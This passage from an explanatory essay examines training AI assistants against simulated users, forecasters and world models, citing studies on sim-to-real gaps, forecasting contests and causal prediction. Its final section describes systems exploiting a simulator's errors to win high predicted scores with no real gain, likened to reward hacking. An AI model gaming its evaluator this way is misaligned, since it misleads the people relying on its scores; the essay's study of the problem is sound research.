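|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings at the end of each conversation would have found the two assistants equally good, but the one trained on hindsight was much better for its users. Even with that assistant, nearly a quarter of decisions led to regret.

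The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the assistants' answers were written in advance. It is therefore convincing evidence of how people reacted to ten sets of answers from each assistant, but weaker evidence about other purchases. The participants also had no money at stake and no real need for the product.

### From one purchase to an open-ended task

When the task is to buy a television with one required feature, the right answer is already in the product table, so the researchers could have used their formula as the reward instead of a simulator. The experiment shows that a judge who knows the outcome gives better feedback, but it doesn't test whether a simulator can predict an outcome that nobody has written down, such as whether a shop's roof will leak in three years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with many stages may need more elaborate simulation.

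They also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation has to look. With a daily discount factor of γ, the part of the maximum possible difference between two policies that lies beyond day N is

$$\gamma^{\,N+1}$$

With γ at 0.99, a year of simulated hindsight leaves out at most 2.5% of that difference. But with γ at 0.99986, the factor for the patient shop owner described earlier, it could leave out 95%. Patient owners need simulations that cover decades, which are the hardest to get right.

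### How closely simulated users resemble people

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against real people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in nine. A majority vote also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

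Larger comparisons have been less favourable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that normally uses simulated customers. They compared these people with 31 language models playing the same roles. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulated customers made the job easier by giving all their details at once, staying polite and quietly trying something else when the agent made a mistake. About 29% of the real people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Models built specially to imitate users instead lowered the agent's success rate, probably because they followed the task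 instructions badly.

These errors matter because they can change which behaviour scores higher, and training depends on that ranking. An error that affected every agent equally would do little harm. Suppose one version of an agent succeeds with 70% of customers who write detailed messages and 40% of those who write short ones, while another succeeds with 66% and 60%. If 1% of customers write short messages, the first version scores higher, by 69.7% to 65.9%. If 29% do, the second scores higher, by 64.3% to 61.3%. Simulating more customers would reduce the random error in these scores but would not correct a wrong proportion of short messages.

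Simulated customers are also poor judges of the conversations. GPT-5.1 rated them more favourably than people did, especially on how human the agent seemed and whether the customer would use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic score, which checks the final state of a database, did no better. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successes, and that 33% of those it marked as passes were failures or only partial successes.

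More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The participants in that study were mostly English-speaking Americans. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, and used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. They grouped the tasks by the agent's success rate with the simulated customer, then compared that rate with its success rate with real people. For Americans, the two rates differed by about 15 percentage points on average. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated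 attempts, it succeeded with 39% of people. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 31%. Some of that last difference may be luck, because a task with a true success rate of 20% produces five failures in a row about a third of the time.

The simulation was less accurate for some groups than for others. The average gap was 11.7 points for Americans who spoke standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American English, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%. A developer who relied on the simulator could not have noticed this. The agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks also depended on which model played the customer. It was 67.0% with one model and 75.9% with another.

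Roboticists have long dealt with a similar problem, the sim-to-real gap. They often vary a simulator's friction, lighting and weights at random so that a robot can't depend on one version of the physics. The equivalent for an assistant would be training with many different simulated users. Zhou and colleagues agree that testing with several simulators makes a result more trustworthy, but adding more simulators won't help if all of them are too polite. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

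Developers already use simulated users for training as well as testing. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained small assistants on the satisfaction that simulated users expressed after each reply. These assistants met more checklist requirements than assistants trained on a separate judge's scores, and their training took less computing power. A checklist can't show whether real users would have been satisfied.

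### Forecasting what will happen in the world

A simulator for a shop or an energy policy has to predict events as well as simulate customers, and AI systems have become much better at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI systems and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same questions. Metaculus's example of a typical question is how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

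*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer difference was nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. After the spring contest, which was also very close, Metaculus warned that a result like this doesn't prove the two sides are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similarly close result on another set of questions, but its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

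These contests show that AI can predict public events over a few months about as well as very good human forecasters. But to judge an action, a simulator has to predict what would happen if somebody took it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

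Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose 90% of shops that cancel roof inspections do so because they have new roofs, which leak 1% of the time, and the other 10% have old roofs, which leak 30% of the time. A good forecaster would predict leaks in 3.9% of shops that cancel. A manager of a shop with an old roof who relied on that figure to cancel inspections would face a risk nearly eight times as high. The manager needs a causal forecast, which compares the same shop with and without inspections. One way to approximate this is to include the roof's age and every other relevant fact in the question, which is practical for an AI system because it can answer thousands of versions of the question.

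Nobody can check a causal forecast directly in the real world, because the shop either has the inspection or doesn't, and we see only one outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this by asking about a simulated world, where researchers can make one change and run events again. In a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast what would happen after a government became a republic. When told about the change, the model made much worse forecasts than it would have by ignoring the change. Adding a condition that changed nothing had almost no effect, so the wording of the question didn't cause the errors. That model is now a year old, and newer ones may do better.

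Models are also worse at predicting the consequences of unusual actions. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) gave models a history of events in simulated systems and asked them to predict the effect of a further event. All of them did well when the event repeated something in the history, and much worse when it went beyond the range they had seen. In those cases, the best language models declined too but still clearly outperformed simple statistical methods. The decline matters for training, which tends to push a system towards actions outside the existing records.

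Contests also take decades to test forecasts that span decades, and they can fail badly when the world changes quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single miss proves little, because an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to explain by luck.

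### How training exploits a simulator's mistakes

Unlike a forecaster in a contest, who answers questions that somebody else chose, a system that trains in a simulator chooses its own actions, and it tends to choose those that the simulator overrates. *RENEW* (2026) describes this as the central weakness of training inside a learned model of the world. The system exploits the model's wrong predictions to earn a high score that doesn't carry over to reality.

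This happens even if the simulator's errors are random and average zero. Suppose none of the plans for a shop would produce any real gain, and the simulator misjudges each plan's value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-looking of 10 plans will then appear to gain about 15 points on average, the best of 1,000 about 32, and the best of a million about 49. Testing more plans raises the predicted gain, but the real gain stays at zero. Rerunning the winning plan wouldn't expose the mistake, because the simulator would repeat it.

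*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the idea precise. A world model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') < J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where J is the average total reward, calculated once with the model's predictions and once with what would really happen. This is the definition of a hackable reward, except that the error lies in the predicted events instead of the scoring. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. It also finds a difference between the two problems. With a short, fixed list of policies, conditions exist that guarantee a reward can't be hacked, but the paper finds no matching conditions that rule out exploiting a world model. Using a simulator only to choose among a few finished systems is therefore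 not automatically safe either.

The paper does find a safe horizon, meaning a number of steps within which a system can avoid a milder form of exploitation. Short predictions are safer partly because errors build up over time. If a simulator gets each day right 99% of the time and one wrong day makes every later day wrong, a 30-day simulation is right about 74% of the time and a one-year simulation less than 3% of the time.

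A short horizon seems to have worked in *Dream-MPC* (2026), whose system learns to swing a two-part pendulum upright by predicting the results of its movements. The rewards it predicted stayed close to those it received, which suggests that it wasn't exploiting its model. The paper attributes this to looking only a short way ahead and replanning after every step, which soon revealed each mistake.

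Neither safeguard helps much with the roof. A 30-day simulation won't show the flood, and a manager who replans every morning gets no sign of a mistake until the roof leaks. Using several simulators and distrusting plans for which their predictions differ would catch some errors, but not errors that all the simulators share. Beyond that, the owner needs records from other shops that stopped inspecting their roofs years ago, including some with roofs as old as this one.
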